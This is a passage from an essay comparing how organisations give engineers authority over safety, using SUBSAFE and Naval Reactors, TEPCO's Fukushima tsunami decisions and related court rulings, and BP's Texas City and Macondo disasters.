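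The Scorpion case shows a limit on SUBSAFE's authority at the time. In 1967 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, allowed a shorter overhaul and deferred the required inspections, because the Navy wanted its submarines back at sea during the Cold War. SUBSAFE's own quality rules had added to the difficulty by reducing the supply of critical parts. The case is weak evidence that certification saves submarines, because the most likely cause of the sinking was the explosion of one of Scorpion's own torpedoes, and Sullivan says that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

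The contrast with the years before 1963 is also weaker if only the post-war years are counted. Twelve of the 15 earlier losses on Leveson's list happened by 1944, and only three between 1945 and 1963. The Navy would have expected about 13 more losses by 2003 at the overall rate of one every three years, but only about six at the post-war rate.

If six is right and losses happen independently, the chance of seeing one or none is just over 1 percent. But that rate is estimated from only three sinkings, and if the true rate was half as high, the chance rises to about 18 percent. Losses probably did become rarer, but designs, materials and the size of the fleet may also have mattered, so we can't tell from these numbers how much SUBSAFE contributed. The earlier count also includes all non-combat losses, while SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and recovery.

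The numbers are even weaker evidence for the effect of separating the powers, because the safety office became independent only in 1985, after 22 years in which no certified submarine had been lost.

More direct evidence comes from a 2005 accident in which USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one crew member and injuring several others. Despite massive damage to the bow, the submarine did not flood, its emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks worked, and it returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE exists to make this kind of recovery possible, although nobody can say how an uncertified submarine would have fared.

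### Naval Reactors

The nuclear reactors on these submarines come under a very different arrangement. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. Its director controls research, design, procurement, construction, certification and operating procedures, and oversees the programme's finances, according to *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (2003). The director is also responsible for safety. The director serves an eight-year term, holds the rank of four-star admiral in the Navy and has a senior post in the Department of Energy. Congress has written this arrangement into law.

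SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that Bowman, then the director, told Congress he was also the chief safety officer. He did not want safety to belong to a separate department that had to impose itself on everyone else, but he kept a small group of full-time safety analysts, partly as an independent check that the organisation was not "normalizing" threats.

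The director's staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable and then looked for one that fitted the budget and schedule. The hull-fitting example followed the same order, but here one person has authority over both steps. If the bad fitting belonged to the reactor plant, the director could reject it, order a replacement and go to the Navy or the Department of Energy for more money. NASA's technical authority never had that kind of control over what the agency bought.

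About 50 people reported directly to Bowman, and when they disagreed, his staff brought him both sides, so he was much less likely than the shuttle's managers in 1986 to miss an objection from below. But nobody inside the programme can overrule a director who makes a bad decision. The Navy tries to reduce this risk by requiring technical experience and written concurrence from every headquarters office with a stake in the matter. The director's long term should also make it harder for others to get their way by waiting for a successor.

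By 2003 the nuclear Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. This is an excellent record, but it is too short to show that the risk is negligible. If the true rate were one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of going that long without one. At that rate, the 103 reactors Bowman was responsible for would have an accident about every 18 years on average.

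The Board took both programmes as models for NASA, but Naval Reactors fits its proposal less neatly than SUBSAFE does because its director holds both technical and financial powers. Both programmes have good records, so separate offices may matter less than the rule both follow, which is to decide what is technically acceptable before considering cost and schedule.

### Could other organisations copy them?

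Leveson thinks private industry could adopt most of SUBSAFE. About 40,000 people take part in the programme. Many of them work for private contractors, which seem able to meet its requirements. But these contractors build for a single customer, which writes the rules and won't accept a submarine without a certificate. A company that sells to the public would have to impose such rules on itself, and it might lose business to a competitor that didn't.

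The same leverage helps protect SUBSAFE's budget. NASA's team called the programme "relatively immune to budget pressures" and gave the reason as "no certification, no submarine". That protection did not extend to the workforce, so an office could keep the right to reject a fitting but lose the people able to judge whether it was sound. By 1998 the Naval Sea Systems Command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It hired 1,000 new ones, for a net gain of only 300, and Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he was still worried about providing adequate technical support.

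Both programmes also have unusually narrow missions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), a US government safety body, cited auditors who listed a "focused mission" among the strengths of Naval Reactors. Leveson similarly argues that SUBSAFE's strict rules are more acceptable because they apply only to work that affects flooding and recovery. If the Navy applied them to everything on a submarine, it would face many more fights over cost.

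The Navy can also specify exactly what SUBSAFE covers, which helps. Its "boundary books" identify the parts that could contribute to flooding, and an inspector can measure the thickness of a fitting's wall. Even so, the Navy changed the certification rules 37 times in the first 11 years.

The Navy had less experience to draw on when it gave the Virginia class computer-controlled steering and diving. It set up several new review groups and studied aviation industry practice. Its engineers wrote ten rules for critical functions, along with an overriding rule that software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. When a new technology has no established method, the contractor recommends an approach and the Navy reviews it, so the technical authority depends more on the company whose work it has to judge.

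## Fukushima Daiichi: an engineering estimate that needed money

In March 2008, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, received a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site. Four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres high, and TEPCO had no defences against a wave above that level. It still had none on 11 March 2011, when seawater from a tsunami knocked out the power supplies for those four reactors, three of which then melted down.

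TEPCO's civil engineers were asking for a large construction project, so they needed someone with a budget to agree, whereas the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch were asking NASA to wait. Much of this account comes from the Tokyo High Court's judgment of 6 June 2025 in a suit by TEPCO's shareholders. The full judgment is on the Courts of Japan website. The judges ruled for the executives but disbelieved parts of their testimony.

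### A warning with a low grade

After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the Japanese government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion to produce official forecasts. In July 2002 its seismologists published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, the undersea plate boundary off Japan's north-eastern coast. They concluded that a "tsunami earthquake", which raises far bigger waves than its shaking suggests, could strike anywhere along the trench with a magnitude of about 8.2. That included the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

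They counted three such earthquakes along the trench in 400 years. At that rate, the expected number of earthquakes in 30 years is 30 × 3/400 = 0.225, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20 percent. They put the chance at 6 percent for any particular stretch of about 200 kilometres.

The assessment was based on only three events, and the panel was unsure where one of them had started. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office doubted that the assessment could justify heavy spending. They would have preferred not to publish it but settled for a warning in the preface about errors in the figures. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence on a scale from A to D, with an A for the size of the earthquake and a C for both its location and its probability.

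The Headquarters could not make a power company act on the assessment, but the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), could. In August 2002 NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the resulting tsunami. A TEPCO civil engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, then consulted a seismologist from the panel, who told him that some members had disagreed. TEPCO offered to treat the assessment as one possibility in a longer research project on tsunami probabilities, and NISA did not object.

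In the meantime TEPCO relied on a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, published in February 2002, that assumed no earthquake on the trench off Fukushima. The plant's original design allowed for a sea level of 3.1 metres, based on the Chilean tsunami of 1960, and the new method raised this to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Of the 29 members of the committee behind the method, 17 worked for power companies, their affiliates or their contractors. The High Court found no evidence of bias in the committee's discussions, and US regulators rated the method among the most advanced in the world. Even so, the operators had a lot of influence over the standard that NISA applied to them.

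### From 15.7 metres to further study

In 2006 NISA told operators to re-check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. By the end of 2007 TEPCO's civil engineering group had concluded that its re-check would have to include the 2002 assessment, and in January 2008 it commissioned a tsunami calculation from a subsidiary. The analysts took a model of the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, which had struck farther north, and moved it to the position on the trench that was worst for Fukushima Daiichi. In the calculation, the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and 13.7 metres at the northern end, but only 9.3 metres directly in front of Units 1 to 4.

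On 10 June 2008 the engineers spent more than an hour and a half presenting this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, who had just become a managing director. They told him that keeping the site dry would take a wall about 10 metres high, built on ground that was already 10 metres high. With an offshore breakwater, the wall could be about 3 metres high. Muto later testified that the meeting did not get as far as discussing construction work, but the High Court did not believe him.

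The engineers admitted to Muto that the 2002 assessment gave no clear grounds for its view of the trench. But nobody could rule that view out scientifically, and experts who would review the re-check for NISA wanted it included. One of the presenters was the engineer who had resisted NISA's request in 2002. According to their slides, showing the current results to outside experts was a risk.

Muto asked for more information on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and ways to protect equipment. By the next meeting, on 31 July, the engineers had estimated that the sea defences would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years, Japan's government investigation committee reported in December 2011. Muto decided to have the Society of Civil Engineers study the earthquake question first, and planning for the sea defences stopped. The Society would revise its method in about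 three years, and TEPCO would use the old one for the re-check if leading academics agreed.

The engineers could commission a calculation and recommend a wall, but they could only advise. No one outside Muto's division had the kind of authority over the design height that the US Navy's technical authority has over the thickness of a hull fitting. The engineers' leverage came from NISA's reviewers, who might reject the re-check if it left out the larger wave. Muto's plan reduced that leverage by seeking the academics' agreement in advance, and most of them gave it. One professor who had favoured including the assessment now called it excessive for the re-check, while another warned that a company would need positive evidence to ignore it.

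Muto told Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the nuclear division, about the problem in early August 2008. In February 2009, at a meeting with the chairman and the president, the head of the nuclear equipment department mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked who they were or why they thought so. Takekuro did ask about Onagawa and Tokai, two other companies' plants, and a civil engineer told him that Onagawa stood on high ground and Tokai was considering modifications. TEPCO's chairman and president had at least heard the 14-metre figure, unlike the launch officials in 1986, who had never heard of the engineers' objection.

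Whether money drove the decision is disputed. In *真実を隠すことはできない！正義を今、求めるこの手に* (2019), Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for the victims, calls the referral to the Society a way to buy time. The High Court accepted that Muto wanted to check a surprising result before committing the company to it. Both could be true, since a manager might reasonably want a second opinion before spending tens of billions of yen, and a three-year study is also a convenient way to put off the expense.

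The value of the wall depended heavily on which probability he believed. Suppose that a flood would cost ¥13.3 trillion, the loss that a court later counted, and that the wall would prevent all of it for 20 years:

| Yearly chance of a flood | Source of the figure | Expected loss over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | TEPCO's study of 2004 | ¥2.7 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | TEPCO's second study, delivered in late March 2011 | ¥27 billion |
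| 1 in 500 | The 2002 assessment, if every such earthquake off Fukushima flooded the site | ¥530 billion |

A wall costing tens of billions of yen looks wasteful in the first row and very cheap in the last. The last row is certainly too high, because the 15.7-metre figure assumed the worst position for the earthquake. The first row also depends on a guess, because its analysts gave even odds that the 2002 assessment was right about the trench. In 2008, nobody at TEPCO had the second study or the ¥13.3 trillion figure. Under Britain's "reasonably practicable" test, the company would at least have had to justify leaving the wall out.

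### Tokai No. 2 and Onagawa

Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai No. 2 plant farther south, faced the same assessment. On 5 August 2008, five days after Muto's decision, its management committee approved planning for defences based on that assessment. When staff learned of TEPCO's plan, some asked whether the delay was acceptable. The company supported TEPCO's approach and left the larger wave out of its own report to NISA, but it began building the defences in December.

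The company calculated that the larger wave would reach 12.24 metres above the local harbour datum. It used waste soil from other works to build an embankment a little over 10 metres high, and fitted waterproof doors, shutters and low barriers to the buildings. It finished this work in September 2009. The High Court noted that the company had not worked out detailed design conditions for the doors and barriers, which did not make the buildings watertight.

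The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres at Tokai No. 2, well below the ground under the main buildings, so it did not test the embankment or the doors. The wall around the seawater pumps probably mattered more. Japan Atomic Power had raised it from about 4.9 metres to 6.1 after Ibaraki prefecture published a tsunami forecast in 2007. Water still got in through a section where workers had not finished sealing the gaps, and the plant lost one of its three emergency diesel generators, but the other two kept the cooling going. The prefecture's forecast had left out the disputed earthquake off Fukushima, so Tokai No. 2 is poor evidence that acting on the 2002 assessment saved a plant. The case better supports the claim that an operator could do modest work in about a year, without shutting down or first resolving the scientific dispute.

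A wave of about 13 metres, similar to the one at Fukushima Daiichi, hit Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant farther north. The plant's main buildings stood at 14.8 metres, but the ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake, which left less than a metre to spare. Some water entered through a seawater intake and disabled two of Unit 2's diesel generators, but the plant kept one outside power line and shut down safely.

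Tohoku Electric had chosen that height around 1970, when its own estimate of the largest tsunami was only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer and former vice-president who sat on the company's expert committee, pressed for a site at roughly 15 metres, and management agreed. This case supports giving the decision to executives, provided they include someone like Hirai. He also had an easier task than TEPCO's engineers in 2008, because Tohoku had not yet built its plant, whereas TEPCO would have had to wall in a working one.

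By 2008, Tohoku Electric was no more cautious than TEPCO. It planned to consult academics on its view that it did not need to design for the earthquake in the assessment, and it supported TEPCO's decision to wait. A choice made almost forty years earlier protected its Onagawa plant from the consequences of that judgement.

### Would the wall have worked?

TEPCO's defenders can point to many people who shared its doubts. In 2004 the Society of Civil Engineers asked six seismologists whether tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench or only where they had happened before. On average they gave 60 percent weight to the first view and 40 percent to the second. The government's Central Disaster Management Council and Fukushima prefecture left the earthquake out of their own plans. A TEPCO spokesman called the 2008 calculation a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without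 reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. Even the engineers who wanted the wall told investigators they had felt no urgency.

The construction time is a stronger argument in Muto's favour. If he had approved the sea defences on 31 July 2008 and construction had taken four years, they would have been ready in mid-2012, more than a year after the tsunami.

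A finished wall might also have failed. In the calculation, the sea came over the northern and southern ends of the site but stayed below ground level in front of Units 1 to 4. A wall designed closely around that calculation could have been low or absent along the front. In 2011 the water came over the front as well, reaching about 11.5 to 15.5 metres around those units. A continuous wall rising to 20 metres would have been much more likely to keep it out.

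In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court relied on this uncertainty when it ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reported that three of the four judges formed the majority. The majority reasoned that if the regulator had ordered sea defences, they would have been designed for the estimated wave and would probably not have held back the much larger real one. According to the summary in the court's *Judgments of the Supreme Court*, Japanese plants at the time relied on walls and breakwaters to keep the whole site dry.

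The remaining options were cheaper measures inside the site, such as watertight doors and sealed rooms for electrical equipment. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have finished these in about two years, which would have been in time.

### The courts disagree

On 13 July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered Muto, Takekuro, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and former president Masataka Shimizu to pay TEPCO ¥13.321 trillion, then about $97 billion (Courts of Japan, 2022). The judges held that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022) and that nuclear operators had to guard against even a remote possibility of disaster. They found it highly probable that prompt orders from the four would have prevented the accident. They also found that a fifth director, Akio Komori, had failed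 in his duty, but only from July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

The criminal courts reached a different conclusion. Court-appointed lawyers had prosecuted Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto over injuries from the explosions and the deaths of 44 people during or because of the evacuation. The prosecution did not argue that a wall would have been ready in time, so it had to show that the three should have shut the plant down. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto (Katsumata had died in October 2024). It agreed that the assessment did not show a realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres. Masahide Maeda, a criminal-law scholar, defends the result in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), arguing that a criminal conviction requires firmer evidence of danger than a damages award does, and that the acquittals therefore did not contradict the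 2022 award.

Three months later the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award as well. In its reasoning, the cost of acting was part of the test for whether executives had to act. The judges argued that if the evidence had been strong enough to oblige executives to build defences, it would also have obliged them to shut the plant down, because the wave might have come during construction. The same calculation predicted flooding at TEPCO's nearby Fukushima Daini plant, which would have had to close too. Together the two plants supplied about 23 percent of the electricity TEPCO's customers used. Fuel for replacement power stations cost 6.9 to 11.2 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 yen for nuclear fuel. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown to the people who would bear those costs, and the judges decided that it wasn't.

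This test is defensible for deciding whether four individuals must pay ¥13 trillion, but it would be a bad rule for running a reactor, because engineers would have to prove a danger serious enough to close the plant before anyone had to fit a watertight door. Thiokol's engineers felt they faced a similar burden the night before Challenger's launch. Japan Atomic Power took intermediate precautions without closing its plant. The High Court responded that the company had not acted out of a belief that a flood was coming, and that before 2011 no operator would have relied on watertight doors alone against so large a wave. It added that directors of nuclear companies should now face a stricter standard.

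The company's own liability is a separate matter because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage regardless of fault. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine evacuee lawsuits, leaving TEPCO liable but not the state, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that the Sendai High Court ordered TEPCO to pay again in October. In a March 2026 case about another company's plan to restart its reactors, a judge said that directors would not normally breach their duty if experts had examined safety first, according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*. Executives therefore have a good reason to consult experts, although Muto had also done so.

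Justice Kusano, one of the Supreme Court judges in the criminal case, agreed with the acquittals on the charges brought. But he wrote, in an opinion that Maeda quotes, that TEPCO should have reported the 2008 calculation to the government promptly, and that its failure to do so might have supported a criminal charge. A report would have cost almost nothing and would have given the figure to an agency with the power to order changes. TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. An earlier report might not have changed much, though, given how easily NISA had backed down in 2002.

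## BP: cost cuts, well design and a safety function with power to intervene

TEPCO's executives put off one large expense, whereas many smaller decisions over more than a decade reduced safety spending at the Texas City oil refinery in Texas. Amoco made some of these decisions before its 1999 merger with the British company BP, which then took over the plant. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Five years later, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. BP responded by creating a safety function that could intervene in its operations.

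### A drum without a flare

The Texas City explosion happened while workers were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. When the tower overflowed, relief valves sent the liquid to a *blowdown drum*, a vessel for catching such releases. Liquid shot out of the drum's stack, which was open to the air, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

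A safer system would have had a drum large enough to hold the liquid and a flare to burn the vapour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), shows that a safety standard BP inherited from Amoco required refineries to phase out open stacks and replace them with such a system during major modifications. In 1997 Amoco replaced this drum and stack with similar equipment. BP managers later said that a like-for-like replacement did not trigger the rule, but the rule contained no such exemption. Amoco's engineering specifications also required approval for departures from them, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone at the refinery had asked for it. At NASA or in the Navy's submarine programme, such a departure would have needed a waiver from a technical authority.

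People had proposed getting rid of the stacks several times:

- In 1992 Amoco's planners left flares out of their ten-year capital plan because regulators seemed unlikely to require them.
- Amoco later turned down a $400 million project, begun in 1993, that would have replaced every blowdown stack at the refinery along with its sewers.
- In 2002 engineers designing a flare line for another unit asked whether to make it big enough for this one too. A smaller line saved $150,000. The refinery manager chose the smaller line and told staff to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".
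- Later that year an environmental project team considered a flare, but it lacked an engineering study that budget cuts had delayed. As the project's estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers cut it back to what the limit on benzene waste required.

The explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, or 10,000 times the $150,000 saved by choosing the smaller line. If $150,000 had been the full cost of preventing the explosion, the larger line would have been worth buying at any chance of such an accident above 1 in 10,000, even without counting the deaths. The full cost was certainly higher, since the drum was also too small. But even at $15 million, prevention would have been worth buying if the chance of such an accident over the life of the equipment was above 1 percent. The unit's blowdown system had already had eight incidents, and the refinery had investigated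 only two of them as safety matters.

### Cuts, and the people who objected to them

Most of the deepest cuts began under Amoco, as these figures from the same investigation show:

| Spending at Texas City | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | −52% |
| Maintenance | 1992–1999 | −41% |
| Capital projects | 1992–2000 | −84% |
| Capital projects for safe operation and legal compliance | 1998–1999 | −45% |

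After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25 percent. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe after years of cuts and refused to carry it out in full, but Texas City came close to the target. In late 2004 BP's refining executives called for a 25 percent cut in the 2005 capital budget. The head of Texas City argued against it and won back less than half the money. The refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit that year. In both cases the effective resistance came from executives who ran refineries, not from safety staff.

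The executives who wanted cuts had some support from an industry comparison, which showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity. But that spending had risen by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, largely because of breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Earlier cuts had probably caused some of the high spending that seemed to justify further cuts.

BP also commissioned an outside review of all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Admiral Bowman, the former director of Naval Reactors, and Nancy Leveson. The panel agreed that spending more does not automatically make a refinery safer, and noted that the industry's leaders in reliability are often not its biggest spenders on maintenance.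 It criticized BP for not making sure that its refineries identified and received the resources they needed.

The panel focused on *process safety*, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks rather than the falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators oversaw process safety, including the system for reviewing 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year. Amoco had kept a central process-safety group under a senior vice-president. After the merger, BP broke up the group and spread its work across the company, which saved money.

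The Baker Panel found that, as a result, BP had "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions. Three line managers made some of the most important decisions about the US refineries, and all three also had to think about production, schedules and budgets. The panel wanted a senior process-safety leader to take part in those decisions.

BP's bonus scheme at Texas City also gave cost more weight than safety. Cost measures made up half of the scheme, and safety made up a tenth. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excluded deaths. The refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever in 2004, but leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP also dropped the completion of process-safety tasks from the bonus formula in 2003, and the completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to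 79 percent in 2004.

The refinery's safety staff warned of the danger before the explosion. In February 2005 the safety manager wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Senior refining executives had also heard a presentation in February about the plant's poor condition, the budget cuts and the three deaths there in 2004. The warnings therefore reached people who could have paid for repairs, but the safety staff could only advise.

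The Baker Panel could not tell whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money for safety, partly because the panel had no access to detailed budget requests and BP's budgets had no separate category for safety. The head of refining said he had never seen BP fail to fund a fix for a known safety problem. He may be right if refinery managers had cut their requests before submitting them, a possibility the panel raised but could not confirm or rule out. In the panel's survey, 49 percent of full-time health, safety and environmental staff at Texas City disagreed that process-safety programmes had adequate funding, compared with 24 percent of operations managers.

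BP accepted that the accident was preventable, but after investigators published preliminary findings on budget cuts, its spokesman said the company did not understand the basis for some of their comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the federal workplace-safety regulator to make companies evaluate the safety effects of budget cuts, mergers and reorganisations. Such a rule would make executives look for dangers before approving a cut, which Texas City's managers had not formally done, but it would not give safety staff a veto over the budget.

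### Four choices at the Macondo well

BP designed the Macondo well, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton provided the cement. In April 2010 the crew finished drilling and began preparing the well for later production. They had to line the bottom of the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pump cement around it to keep oil and gas out.

A presidential commission later listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout when less risky alternatives were available. Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was "Avoidable"* (2011) reports that seven of them saved time. The best documented decision was how many *centralisers* to use. These devices hold the casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing sits to one side, cement flows up the wider gap and can leave channels of drilling mud in the narrower one, and gas can escape through those channels.

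*The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes how the number of centralisers fell to six. BP's original designs called for 16 or more, but the supplier had only six of the preferred type, which screw into the casing. On 15 April, Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, ran a simulation suggesting that six were too few. Gregory Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers, got a senior manager's permission to order 15 more of a different type, which slide onto the casing. The simulation predicted less severe channelling with 21 in place.

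John Guide, who led BP's wells team, had been out of the office and objected the next day, after an engineer on the rig reported that the new centralisers had separate collars to hold them in place. Guide distrusted this design because the pieces could slip or catch on other equipment, and he counted 45 extra pieces that might come off in the well. He also noted that installing the new centralisers would take ten hours. Another BP engineer wrote that the team would "probably be fine" without them and that Guide was right about risk and reward, and BP used six centralisers.

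Gagliano could only advise. Walz had more authority and a senior manager behind him, but Guide still prevailed. Nothing in the National Commission's account suggests that anyone outside the project had to approve using six centralisers in a well designed for at least 16. Guide did, however, have a technical argument as well as a concern about ten hours of rig time. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, investigators were unsure whether the shortage of centralisers directly caused the blowout, but they criticised how BP had managed the choice.

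Three more of the nine decisions appear in ENR's *Commission Details Failings Behind Gulf Oil Spill Disaster*:

- *The cement tests.* Halliburton supplied a foamed cement, which is lighter than ordinary cement but can fail if the foam is unstable. The safer course was to wait for laboratory results showing that it would hold. The companies went ahead without them.
- *The cement evaluation log.* After the cement sets, specialists can lower instruments into the well to check how well it has bonded. BP had a contractor's crew on the rig to do this, but sent them home on the morning of the blowout, which saved several hours.
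- *The spacer.* This fluid keeps drilling mud apart from the seawater that replaces it. BP could have used an ordinary one. It used an unusual mixture of leftover materials instead, as a way to dispose of them.

Involving an expert did not always lead to the more cautious choice. BP's engineers switched to a shorter casing, called a liner, when early simulations suggested that they could not reliably cement a full-length one. The liner would have been easier to cement but more prone to leaks over the life of the well. Others at BP resisted, and the team brought in the company's own cementing expert, who corrected some of the simulation inputs. The new results favoured the full-length casing and BP went back to it, so a rule requiring the expert's agreement would not have changed the decision.

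The commission wrote that, "whether purposeful or not", many of the companies' risky decisions saved them significant time and money, as quoted in ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. It did not say that anyone had consciously cut corners. The time savings are well established, but they show only that the incentives favoured the riskier choices, which is consistent with both deliberate corner-cutting and Vaughan's explanation of Challenger.

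### A safety function with power to intervene

On 29 September 2010, two days before Bob Dudley took over as chief executive, BP announced a new function called Safety and Operational Risk. Under the terms in BP's *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit* (2010):

- its head, Mark Bly, would report directly to the chief executive;
- its own experts would work inside BP's operating units, including refineries and exploration projects;
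- it would make sure that all operations followed common standards, and would audit them;
- it could intervene in all aspects of BP's technical activities.

This dealt with much of what the Baker Panel had criticised. The experts would belong to a separate chain of command but work close enough to an operation to see what was happening. In testimony to Congress in 2011, BP called the function "centralized", a change from the scattered arrangement that followed the Amoco merger.

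Accounts differed slightly on who could intervene. A BP spokesman told The Wall Street Journal (2010) that staff who found work below standard could go straight to Bly, who had "the operational authority to stop it". According to Claims Journal (2010), the representatives in each business unit could intervene themselves. The difference matters when decisions move quickly, as when Guide and Walz disagreed over parts that had already reached the rig. An expert who had to call London first might have been too late.

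Either way, the safety function could stop work, not just advise. Bly answered to a chief executive who could presumably overrule him, though, so this power was not quite a veto in the sense used earlier.

BP said the new procedures would have prevented the Deepwater Horizon accident because specialists could have vetoed the decisions that caused it. This claim is plausible for the decision on centralisers, if the specialist had treated the original design as a requirement. It is less convincing for the choice of casing, since BP's own expert had supplied the corrections that favoured it. Before the blowout, the crew ran a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. Federal regulations gave no basic procedure for the test and no minimum criteria for passing it, so the safety function would have had to write a standard before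 a specialist could stop work for breaking it.

The announcement gave the function no control over the operating units' budgets, but the power to stop an operation can force spending. If safety staff at Texas City could have kept the unit shut until its drum met the company's own standard, the refinery manager would have had to buy a flare or lose the unit's output. SUBSAFE has the same leverage, which is limited to enforcing the standard. Safety staff could not use it to get equipment safer than the rules require, and could not easily use it to prevent a cut to training or staffing that broke no particular rule.

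The function also needed enough people to use its powers. Nigel Bowker, a former BP safety manager, told The Wall Street Journal that it would need proper management attention, staff and resources. BP's record gave reason to doubt that such support would last. The company had made a similar move after Texas City, Claims Journal noted. In 2009 the federal workplace regulator fined BP $87 million for failing to fix problems identified after the explosion there, according to OE Digital's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*. Unlike Naval Reactors, the new function had no basis in law. A chief executive had created it, and a later one could shrink it, just as BP had broken up Amoco's process-safety group.

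BP's later safety record can't show whether the safety function worked. Company-wide leak counts are more useful than injury rates, but BP sold the Texas City and Carson refineries in 2013, so its total could have fallen even if the plants it kept were no safer.

Single accidents are also hard to interpret. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at the refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which BP then operated. Toledo had produced some of the worst results in the Baker Panel's survey about sixteen years earlier. In that survey, 63 percent of the refinery's full-time health, safety and environmental staff disagreed that process-safety programmes had adequate funding, though the group had fewer than 25 people. The long gap makes it hard to connect the survey to the fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) cited its investigation of the fire when it looked back at Texas City and urged companies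 to learn from past disasters. The fire shows that BP's safety arrangements did not prevent every fatal accident, but to judge the safety function itself, we would need to know whether its staff had seen the danger beforehand and whether anyone overruled them.

### The right to stop a job

Many industrial companies also give every worker the right to stop work. This right is valuable, but it doesn't extend to budgets. A worker uses it against an immediate danger, and the job can resume once someone has removed the danger. The missing flare at Texas City was a danger every day the unit ran, so a worker using the right against it would have had to stop the unit every morning for years, until somebody approved the money for a flare.

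The right could still have helped on the day of the explosion. Managers knew before the start-up that the tower's level indicator, a sight glass and a pressure valve were not working properly, and BP's rules required them to clear non-essential people from the area. Anyone who knew this had good grounds to hold the start-up until workers had repaired the instruments and emptied the trailers. Once the start-up was under way, the operators had much less reason to stop it, because the faulty indicator showed the level falling. The contractors in the trailers, who were in the most danger, were not running the unit.

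Workers also have to believe that they can safely use the right to stop work. In the Baker Panel's survey, 43 percent of operators at Texas City and 52 percent at Toledo disagreed that they could challenge refinery management over process safety without fear of negative consequences, compared with 14 percent at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington state. Fewer operators said the same about challenging their own supervisors (28 percent at Texas City, 25 percent at Toledo and 9 percent at Cherry Point). The survey did not ask about stopping work, but it suggests that workers found it easier to question their supervisors than the managers who controlled the money. Consultants at Texas City had heard many stories of workers reporting dangerous conditions and being told that "the unit cannot come down now".

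## Aircraft and medicines: employees with legal power to withhold approval

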